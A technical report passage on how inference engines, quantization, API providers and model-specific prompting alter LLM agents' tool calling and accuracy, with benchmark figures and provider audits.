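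The third fault made vLLM discard good tool calls. In Kimi K2's format, each call in the history has an ID such as `functions.search:0`. Some of the test conversations contained IDs without the `functions.` prefix, and the model sometimes copied that pattern. vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the ID at the full stop and taking the second piece. `search:2` has no second piece, so the parser raised an error and discarded the whole call. Moonshot AI's API avoids the problem by renaming old IDs before the model reads them, but someone who downloads the weights would not know about this step.

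Moonshot AI's Kimi team changed the template to declare the missing parameter and to accept both text and lists. It also advised users to rename old IDs. In a new run, the model attempted 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid and 318 were not. These figures are from the post's table. In the post's text, the figures are 971 and 316, but the table's figures are better to use because they add up to 1,325 and match Moonshot AI's own listing.

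### Trigger F1 and schema accuracy

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* scores a run like this with two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of attempted tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema:

$$\text{schema accuracy} = \frac{\text{valid tool calls}}{\text{attempted tool calls}}$$

Trigger F1 measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. Let TP be the number of requests on which both make a call, FP the number on which only the tested system does, and FN the number on which only the official API does. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and F1 combines them:

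$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24% against the official API, for an F1 of 83.57%. These figures imply that both systems made a tool call on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on 239 and the official API alone on 188. The test samples at temperature 0.6, so the official API's own runs also differ from one another. When Moonshot AI compared those runs, the F1 averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%. As far as this test can show, the repaired system is as good as the official API at calling tools when needed.

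Trigger F1 takes the official API's choices as correct, so it measures how closely a system matches those choices, not whether a call was a good idea. Schema accuracy can mislead because it covers only the calls a system attempts. Before the fixes, vLLM attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 were valid, giving a schema accuracy of 88%. Afterwards it was 76%, so by that measure alone the broken system looks better than the repaired one. The failure is clear from trigger F1, which could not have exceeded about 33% before the fixes even if the official API had made a call on all 248 of those requests.

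A team can run this kind of check on its own engine with *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of the EvalScope evaluation toolkit. It contains 2,000 of the requests, along with the official API's answers, for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some of the 318 invalid calls were to tools not listed in the request. For example, the model might call an image generator that had been used earlier in the conversation but was no longer listed. SGLang's schema accuracy on the same test was similar, at 73%, so the problem was not specific to vLLM. Moonshot AI's API blocks calls to unlisted tools with a component called the "Enforcer", which vLLM lacked at the time.

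### One request, four servers

Kimi K2 at least reached the model. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to four engines, using small models, and got four different results:

| Engine | Result |
|---|---|
| Ollama | Rejects the request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 and accepts it for the other models |
| llama.cpp | Runs Phi-3 and Gemma-3 from the same files, which answer in text |
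| vLLM | Rejects the request until the operator enables tool calls and names a parser |
| SGLang | Accepts the request but returns the call as ordinary text unless the operator names a parser |

Ollama decides whether a model supports tool calls by checking for a flag in the model's template before the model runs. In Tang and Zheng's setup, when Ollama rejected a request to Phi-3, the scaffold retried, gave up and recorded a generic error as if it were the model's reply. An analysis that counted tool calls would then score Phi-3 at 0%, even though the model had not processed any tokens.

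Even when an engine accepts tool definitions, the model may not produce valid calls. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced a valid call in 60% of its turns when Ollama passed it the tool definitions in the usual way, in 80% when the prompt also listed the tools and the exact format in plain text, and in 92% with the plain-text list alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, the three figures were 60%, 82% and 44%, probably because the text-only version bypassed a call format it had learned in training. Each figure is a rough average over only eight task instances, but the results suggest that no single way of presenting tools suits every model.

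Parsers are also specific to a model version. In *IntentKV* (2026), SGLang's parser for newer GLM models garbled the tool calls of the older GLM-4-9B-Chat. The start-up command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) specifies separate tool-call and reasoning parsers made for that model. Reasoning can also cause a model to omit a tool call. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), 23% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM failed because the model planned its final tool call while reasoning, then ended its turn without writing it. With reasoning turned off, one failure remained, and it had a different cause.

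### Forcing valid calls

Constrained decoding prevents most format errors. At each step, the engine sets the probability of every token that could not continue a valid tool call to zero. With it, the refund agent could never call `refund_order`, because the engine would block the name at the first token where it no longer matched any tool on the list.

When Tang and Zheng constrained nine small models in this way, every model wrote a valid call in all eight single-step trials. But in a full task, a model that must write a tool call on every turn cannot signal that it has finished. One Qwen model took 869 turns before the researchers stopped it.

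The opposite failure can occur when a developer gives the refund agent tools and also requires its final answer to fit a JSON schema. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which the engine applied the schema from the first token. The tokens that open a tool call don't fit the schema, so the engine blocked them and the model could not call any tool. Further training did not help because the block came from the engine rather than the weights. The paper proposes letting the model use its tools without the constraint first, then applying the schema only to the final answer.

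Engines have improved since the Kimi K2 case. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM now include MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a library for constrained decoding. According to vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser* documentation, vLLM by default constrains Kimi K3's tool calls when the developer requires a call. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM constrains its calls only if a tool is marked "strict". According to the same page, the parser still can't distinguish the model's real end marker from the same marker inside an argument.

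### Fewer bits per weight

Many local models run with quantized weights, which the engine stores in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and chooses a scale for each. If a group's allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3. The standard Ollama downloads in Tang and Zheng's study were 4-bit versions, so a developer who picks a model by name may get a quantized version without asking for it.

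Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested the effect on agents with τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer over several turns. They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model on vLLM. No model's score changed significantly, but the failures of Gemma-4-31B on telephone support did:

| Gemma-4-31B, 456 attempts | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
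| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Tool calls to tools the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed tool calls per attempt | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Attempts stopped for too many failed calls | 5 | 46 |

The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per attempt, and the agent often recovered. If attempts with more than two failed calls counted as failures, the 16-bit version would lead by 16.7 points. Jang and colleagues calculated this from the existing logs and did not rerun the agents under the stricter limit.

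The 4-bit model also made the same kinds of mistakes as the 16-bit model. Only 3 of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools named a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried. Nearly all the calls were to real tools on the customer's side, such as one for switching on airplane mode. Jang and colleagues suggest that quantization, like rounding, can change which of several nearly tied options the model picks, so it makes its usual mistakes more often. They couldn't check this directly because they had no token probabilities.

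Besides the Gemma result, only one of the ten combinations of model and domain had a significant rise in errors, from 0.3% to 1.2% of calls. Qwen-3.6-27B almost never called a missing tool at either precision. The 8-bit weights did not significantly harm any model. For Gemma, a prompt that repeated the tool list after each failed call cut the 4-bit error rate to 2.9% and raised the model's score to 71.3%.

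Lyu and colleagues tested whether individual 4-bit decisions are worse than 16-bit ones, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark. At the first step where the two versions acted differently, they substituted the 16-bit action and let the 4-bit model continue. This changed the outcome of 15.5–20.9% of attempts, but it turned about as many successes into failures as failures into successes. Substituting an action from a second 4-bit version, made with different sample data, changed about as many outcomes. Just reversing the order of a tool call's arguments in the history also changed some outcomes. Much of the apparent damage from quantization may therefore be the same reshuffling of outcomes that rounding causes, although the study was too small to rule out that 16-bit actions are better by a few points.

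Coding agents also changed how they worked when run with 4-bit weights. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four older models competition problems and a tool for running Python. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 16-bit weights solved 17 problems without the tool and 10 with it. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without the tool and 25 with it. No model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but all three Qwen models scored 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with both 4-bit methods, which suggests a small loss.

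Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*. They found that 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1–3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10–15% on realistic applications. Their models are older than Jang's, which may explain part of the difference.

The scoring rule can change which quantized version of a model looks better. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models recovered from temporary tool failures. With one prompt, the 4-bit Llama was 17.5 points ahead when Hu scored each version only on the tasks it could complete when no tools failed. The two versions tied on the tasks that both could complete under that condition. Across all tasks, the measure closest to what a user would experience, the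 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead.

Findings are more consistent at very low precision. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish at precisions from 8 bits down to 2, and all three collapsed below 3 bits. At 3 bits and above, the results depended on the model. One with 11 billion parameters did surprisingly well at 3 bits, while another was so poor at using tools that precision hardly mattered above 2 bits.

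## The same model from different API providers

When a customer uses an open model through an API, the provider chooses the inference engine, the numerical precision and many default settings, so the same model can behave differently between providers. The largest measured differences come from output caps, failed requests, faulty handling of tool calls and reasoning that gets lost between steps. A provider could also secretly substitute a cheaper model, and statistical tests can detect some substitutions. Closed models are available from fewer providers, but faults at those providers also change agents' behaviour.

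### What the provider decides

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to a hosted copy of Gemma-4-31B. The shop can't see which engine runs the model, how many bits each weight has, what the prompt looks like after the provider applies a template, or how busy the servers are. The real output cap may be lower than the advertised one, and the provider can change any of this without notice.

Many customers send requests through a router such as OpenRouter, which translates each request into the chosen provider's format and can drop a setting when it does. Unless the customer names a provider, the router may also send two steps of the same trajectory to different providers.

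*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 endpoints on OpenRouter, each one provider's version of Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Eight used 4-bit weights, two added their own system prompt, and nine had no stated precision. Six appeared not to apply the temperature setting, because their outputs at temperatures 0 and 1 did not differ significantly. That check used only 20 prompts and the first 16 tokens of each answer. Five of the six served Gemma, which is unusually insensitive to temperature, so some of them may have applied the setting.

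### Epoch AI's provider tests

Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, through several providers and averaged four runs for each score. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each provider's GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the simulated customer, so a fault in either role could make a task fail.

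Scores differed between providers for every model, though by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI found these faults:

| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | Six providers, mostly with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off responses below the output cap | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| Output cap lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
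| Reasoning effort lost between OpenRouter and the provider | Amazon Bedrock, with gpt-oss |
| No response within 10 minutes | A few requests |
| Endless repetition up to the cap | Rare |

gpt-oss performed the same on Bedrock at low, medium and high effort because the effort setting was lost. A developer who raised the effort to improve the agent would have seen no change and might have blamed the model. gpt-oss also needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, so some providers with lower caps were left out of its test.

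Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. A provider that fails to answer 10% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right would score 72%, the same as one that answers every question and gets 72% right. The gaps between providers therefore reflect both the reliability of the service and the quality of the model's answers. This is a fair way to compare providers, since an agent can't use an answer that never arrives, but a low score is weak evidence that a provider has degraded the model. Epoch AI doesn't score errors this way on its own leaderboard. With 198 questions and four runs, small gaps could also be due to chance.

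Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a recent release, than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is typical because new models tend to have serving bugs that engineers fix over time. If a developer switches to a new open model in its first weeks, the results may therefore reflect these bugs as much as the model's ability.

### Accuracy and failed requests, measured separately

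In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and providers, launched an index that compares each provider's copy of a model with a reference copy. The company runs the reference copy itself, with the developer's recommended settings. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to three sets of tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard questions and 25 questions about long documents. The company runs each set between 3 and 25 times.

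Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 providers of gpt-oss-120b. The table shows six of them as of autumn 2026.

| Provider | Accuracy, relative to reference | Failed requests | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% | 11.2 | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 11.9% | 11.0 | $0.07 |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% | 86.0 | $0.09 |
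| Cerebras | 92% | 0.7% | 0.9 | $0.76 |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% | 16.6 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% | 6.3 | $0.21 |

DeepInfra nearly matched the reference's accuracy but failed on almost a third of requests. Google Vertex had the lowest accuracy of the 15 providers, although none of its requests failed. Price is a poor guide to accuracy, since the cheapest provider, CoreWeave, matched the reference.

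Retries can make up for a lot of failed requests. If each request fails with probability 0.316, an agent that needs 20 successful calls and never retries will almost never finish. With up to three retries per call, it completes all 20 about 82% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent, which is optimistic because a provider that is over capacity now will probably still be over capacity a second later.

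A composite score can understate how much a poor endpoint harms an agent. On the tool-calling tasks, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. That is 41% lower, but an endpoint that matched the reference on the other two tests would still have an overall index of 86%. Artificial Analysis attributes the difference to how providers parse and format tool calls, which can go wrong in the same ways as Kimi K2's calls did on vLLM.

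Output caps did the most harm to GLM-5.2. On the hard questions, the endpoints with the tightest caps scored at most half as much as the reference. For both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring endpoints also wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference. A customer can check this easily, since most APIs report the number of output tokens. The provider doesn't always matter much, though. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints matched the reference.

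*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) also compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b. According to the paper, the accuracy scores were measured on live endpoints and only the energy figures were modelled. Composite scores across several benchmarks ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. The abstract and the table's caption give the gap as 12.5 points, but the scores in the table support 9.5. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so either figure amounts to about three or four problems, and the paper gives no margin of error for the gap.

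Gao and colleagues blame quantization, because the six endpoints with 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 they class as 16-bit. This explanation is doubtful. Artificial Analysis' reference setup shows that most of the model's original weights are already in a 4-bit format, so storing them in 8 bits should lose little. Gao and colleagues also treat Cerebras as the full-precision standard, but it reached only 92% of the reference in Artificial Analysis' test. Their appendix names 24 endpoints for the model instead of 19. *Token Arena* adds some support to the finding that endpoints differ, but is weak evidence about why.

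### Context length, speed and error messages

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) uses traffic and tests from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to providers of open models. Providers' listed prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the developer's own price, but speed and context length varied much more.

A shorter context window matters only when a task doesn't fit in it, but the task is then impossible, so Li and colleagues treat context length as a requirement that a provider either meets or doesn't. The usable length can also be shorter than advertised. In *Token Arena*, the longest context at which gpt-oss-120b stayed at least 90% accurate ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens across endpoints. A scaffold that summarises its history at 130,000 tokens would do so too late for the endpoint with the shortest usable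 context.

Speed matters to an agent mainly because scaffolds time out on slow requests. Li and colleagues found that the share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others, though they don't disclose what they count as slow. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing a provider for each request made output about 90% faster on average than using DeepSeek's own API. They did not check whether the answers were equally good. Several of them work for the team behind AI Ping, which benefits if routing looks useful, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

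Some providers also reported failures with the wrong status code, which can cause an agent to handle them incorrectly. Some returned 200, which means success, with an empty response or an error message. The refund agent's scaffold might treat an empty response as the model's decision to do nothing. Others returned 400, which means that the request was faulty, when the fault was on the server. Code that follows the usual rule of not retrying after a 400 would then give up when it should try again.

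### When the API format drops the reasoning

According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported a much larger effect. Its M2 model scored 23 points higher on a version of tau-bench through MiniMax's own API than through the standard Chat Completions format.

MiniMax (2025) gives the cause. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on that reasoning in later steps, but the standard format has no way to send it back to the model. Suppose the refund agent reasons that order A173 qualifies for a refund, provided nobody has paid one already, and then looks up the payment history. At the next step the model can see the payment history but not why it asked for it. MiniMax compared M2's scores with and without the earlier reasoning:

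| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The 23-point difference is the largest of the five, and the loss on software repair was only 2.2 points. MiniMax had a commercial reason to publish these numbers, since the same post recommends its official API. But the mechanism is convincing, and it fits the smaller gain that OpenAI measured when its own models could keep their reasoning.

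A format that supports returning the model's earlier reasoning helps only if the scaffold sends that reasoning back. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its version of the OpenAI format, and the developer's code has to include that field in the next request. Anthropic's format also supports sending reasoning back, but MiniMax found that many applications still left it out. Xiaomi's *[Important Notice]Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* describes a stricter approach. With thinking turned on, the API for Xiaomi's MiMo models returns an error if a conversation with tool calls lacks the earlier reasoning. Developers can notice an error much more easily than a slight decline in an agent's planning.

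### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers of open models have an interest in how other companies serve them, because users tend to blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 for this reason. Before that, users had reported odd scores, and Moonshot had made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode and check that earlier reasoning was returned correctly. It then noticed a sharp difference between its own API and a third party's on one benchmark, tested other providers, and found that such differences were widespread.

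The verifier has six checks, each aimed at a particular kind of fault:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the provider enforces the required settings; the other checks wait until it passes |
| OCRBench | Whether image input works at all, in five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Preprocessing of varied images |
| AIME 2025 | Long outputs, which expose cache bugs and damage from quantization |
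| K2VV ToolCall | Trigger F1 and schema accuracy |
| SWE-bench | Complete coding tasks with an agent; not public |

The AIME check allows 98,304 output tokens per answer, so it should also detect a provider that sets a low output limit. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a provider can run it more easily than most customers can.

Moonshot AI published scores only for its own API, including 98.4% on AIME 2025, and promised a public leaderboard of other vendors. It also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the companies it is testing. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), a newsletter about the earlier tool-call test, Moonshot AI promoted its official API as giving a major boost to tool calls, citing the evaluation company Andon Labs. Publishing most of the tests reduces this conflict of interest, because a vendor that disputes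 a bad result can run them itself. A third party that runs its own reference copy of the model, as Artificial Analysis does, is still a more neutral judge.

### Faults at closed providers

A closed model may also run on several kinds of hardware under one name. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping bugs made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025.

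One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context length. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in load balancing made it much more common. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. If it had affected requests independently, an agent that made 20 calls in that hour would have had a 97% chance of encountering the bug at least once.

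A misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's chips corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and of Sonnet 4 for about eight. The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. It disrupted the step that finds the most likely tokens before the software samples one. Because the symptoms differed between platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had deployed mitigations for all three bugs by 12 September.

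Similar problems continued in 2026. In February, Microsoft's hosted GPT-4.1 began to return Python code on a single line. Microsoft (2026) told a customer that a fault on its servers had dropped the tokens for new lines and indentation, which Python needs to run. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed responses to some customers for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of the incident notice.

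Products built on a model can get worse while the API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding agent and related products. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this a month later. It also added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and the score on one evaluation fell by 3%. The third change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it was doing things, repeated itself and chose odd tools, which is broadly consistent with MiniMax's results. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and it took over a week to find.

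### Testing for a substituted model

A provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. A tester who has the weights of the advertised model can detect this from a batch of responses, but not from a single response.

The method of Mei and colleagues measures how surprising each response is to that model. The surprisal of a token is −ln of its probability. In the earlier example, the refund agent issues a refund with probability 0.87, escalates with 0.12 and denies with 0.02, so the surprisals are 0.14, 2.14 and 4.14. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.44. Subtracting this average gives a refund −0.30, an escalation 1.70 and a denial 3.70. If the advertised model wrote the text, these differences tend to cancel out over many tokens. If another model wrote it, that model's unusual choices push the total up. Dividing the total for a response by its standard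 deviation gives the score

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where s is a token's surprisal, H is the average surprisal at that position and σ² is its variance.

An honest provider might use a higher temperature, which would make every response look more surprising. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 reasonable configurations, with different temperatures, penalties and precisions. The limit was 5 to 8 responses in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

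With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers assumed that these endpoints were honest, but the low rates also suggest that none of them was replacing much of its traffic with a very different model. To test detection, the researchers mixed in real responses from other models. When these made up 10% of a batch, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU.

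A substitute model is harder to detect when it is closely related to the original. When the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of responses, the test caught the substitution 33% of the time on short answers. On long answers from the Qwen developer's own platform, the test almost never caught it, even when the older model gave 25% of the responses. A flag also doesn't prove fraud. One Qwen endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones.

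*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that generates a set of answers to each prompt locally and ranks the API's answer among them. If the local and API answers come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. The paper uses the test to look for a 4-bit version of a Gemma model served in place of the original. Mei and colleagues found that their adaptation of the rank test never detected a 10% substitution once it had to tolerate the same range of honest configurations as their own test.

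The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same model. Mei and colleagues count some configurations with 4-bit weights as acceptable, so their test often passes a quantized model by design. A customer who objects to 4-bit weights needs a narrower definition, but the test will then wrongly flag more providers that only use a different temperature or penalty.

Neither test works for Claude or GPT-6, because customers don't have the weights. They can only compare current outputs with samples they saved earlier. This may show that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights, the engine or a hidden prompt.

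## What a prompt relies on in its model

Developers tune a prompt by trying it on one model, so the finished prompt depends on how that model behaves. It may rely on the model to extend a rule to similar cases, keep its replies short, or accept the start of an answer and complete it. A different model, or a new version of the same one, can behave differently in any of these ways. Some differences cause an immediate error, but most only change how the agent behaves. Much of the evidence about these changes in behaviour comes from the companies that sell the models.

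### Sensitivity and portability

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes when only the prompt's wording changes. For example, the refund agent might become stricter after a developer replaces "damaged" with "broken" in its instructions. Prompt portability is how well the same prompt works on a different model. If the refund agent becomes stricter after the developer replaces its model, the prompt is not fully portable.

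Rewriting a prompt for a new model is worthwhile only if different wordings suit different models. A rewrite would not improve results on a model that did equally well with every reasonable wording, and if the same wording were best on every model, the same prompt could be used for all of them.

There is evidence that rewording a prompt affects models differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. If each paraphrase had shifted every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same. Noise can also swap two closely matched models, though, so a changed ranking is not conclusive evidence.

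In the best-known early result, formatting choices such as separators, capital letters and spacing moved scores by up to 76 points (Sclar and colleagues, 2024, cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, 2025). Wording also had large effects, with Llama-2-70B-chat scoring 9% on its worst prompt and 55% on its best. These are extreme cases from old models.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found that almost all the chat models were less sensitive than the base models they came from. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks but can matter a lot for agents. Its test of gpt-oss on science questions fits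 the conclusion about simple benchmarks.

Decisions may be more sensitive than factual answers. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, gave five models seven economic decision problems, such as how to split a sum of money with another player. They changed only the framing, for example whether a player was "Employee 47" or "Player A". They then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from the payoffs in some framings, and tested it on another. It often predicted worse than one fitted to the new framing directly, so the choices must have depended on details that should not matter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was steadier than the others, but none of the five is recent. (The paper calls this property "portability", although it is sensitivity in the sense used here.)

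The evidence for what makes a prompt specific to a model varies a good deal:

| What the prompt relies on | Evidence that models differ |
|---|---|
| Roles, tool names and prefills | Documentation; a mismatch often causes an error |
| How literally the model takes instructions | Vendors' statements and one production case |
| Default length and style | Vendors' statements |
| Worked examples | Experiments, mostly on open models; vendors' statements for the newest |
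| Position in the context | One experiment on open models; developers' experience |
| The scaffold | Experiments with coding agents |

Training data and training methods are the obvious explanation for these differences, but vendors publish too little about either for outsiders to check.

### Roles, tools and prefills

The correct place for tool results in a conversation depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 models take them in a message with the role `ipython`, OpenAI's Chat Completions format uses the role `tool`, and Claude's API puts them inside a user message. A good chat template handles these differences for the developer. A developer who builds the prompt by hand for one model and then switches may give the new model a conversation in a layout that did not appear in its training. It is reasonable to infer that the new model would then perform worse, since using the wrong message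 markers does similar harm.

Tool names can also be specific to a version. Anthropic renamed its text-editing tool from `str_replace_editor` to `str_replace_based_edit_tool` and removed the undo command. Claude Haiku 4.5 supports only the new version, so a prompt that tells the agent to undo a bad edit now refers to a command that doesn't exist.

Smaller changes may not cause an error. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude models from 4.5 onwards keep line breaks at the end of a tool's text arguments, whereas calls from earlier models lost them. If the refund agent copies "A173" with a line break after it and the payment code looks for an exact match, the code will report that the order does not exist.

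A prefill is the beginning of a reply, written by the developer for the model to continue. Starting the refund agent's reply with an opening brace used to be an easy way to get JSON. Since Claude 4.6, the API has rejected requests that end with a prefill. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends structured outputs instead, which constrain the reply to a schema. Developers also used prefills to skip introductory phrases, resume interrupted replies and avoid unnecessary refusals. Each of these uses now needs its own replacement, usually an instruction. Google's *Prompt design strategies* still recommends a related technique for Gemini, in which the developer ends the prompt with the first lines of an outline and the model completes it.

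A setting can also interact with an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that with thinking turned off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its message to the user. The turn ends normally but the call never runs, so a customer might see the text of a refund request and never get the refund. The model may also leak internal tags into its reply. An instruction not to think makes this more likely, so a line added earlier to keep the output clean could now cause leaked tags.

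### How literally the model takes instructions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results. Earlier models interpreted some instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally, so Anthropic told users to re-tune their prompts and scaffolds. According to the migration guide, the model does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, particularly at lower effort levels.

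Suppose the refund agent's prompt contains these two lines:

```
For damaged items, check the payment history before issuing a refund.
Keep messages to the customer short.
```

A model that reads the first line loosely may check the payment history for late and missing items too, because the reason for checking is the same. The developer sees the agent check every time and doesn't notice that the prompt asks for this only for damaged items. A more literal model may check only damaged items, and refund a late parcel twice. Changing "For damaged items" to "For every refund" would fix this. The example is invented, but it follows from the behaviour Anthropic describes.

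Anthropic gives a similar case for Opus 5. If a code-review prompt asks for only high-severity problems, the model may follow that literally and report fewer problems than earlier models did. An evaluation that counts reported bugs could then show a decline even if the model has become better at finding them. Anthropic suggests asking for every problem and filtering the results in a separate step.

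Models don't all become more literal with each release. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a model that is better at inferring what the user wants, so developers often don't need to prescribe every step. But repeating a line such as "ask first" can make it request approval for safe, expected actions. If a shop wrote "ask first" in three places to restrain an older model, its refund agent might ask permission to look up an order under the new one.

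Emphasis causes similar problems. Developers used to write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models called tools too rarely. Anthropic warns that such lines may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call the tool too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends saving words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields.

### Default length, style and checking

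Instructions about length and style adjust a model's defaults, so the same instruction has a different effect when the defaults change. Developers report the following differences between their recent models.

| Model | Default | Suggested change to an old prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Longer replies than earlier Opus models | Ask explicitly for brevity |
| GPT-5.6 | Shorter replies than GPT-5.5 | Check whether "be concise" still helps |
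| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed replies with lists and tables | Ask for plain paragraphs if needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Less formatting and fewer progress updates | Remove rules against formatting and long updates |
| Gemini 3 | Direct, efficient answers | Ask for detail if needed |

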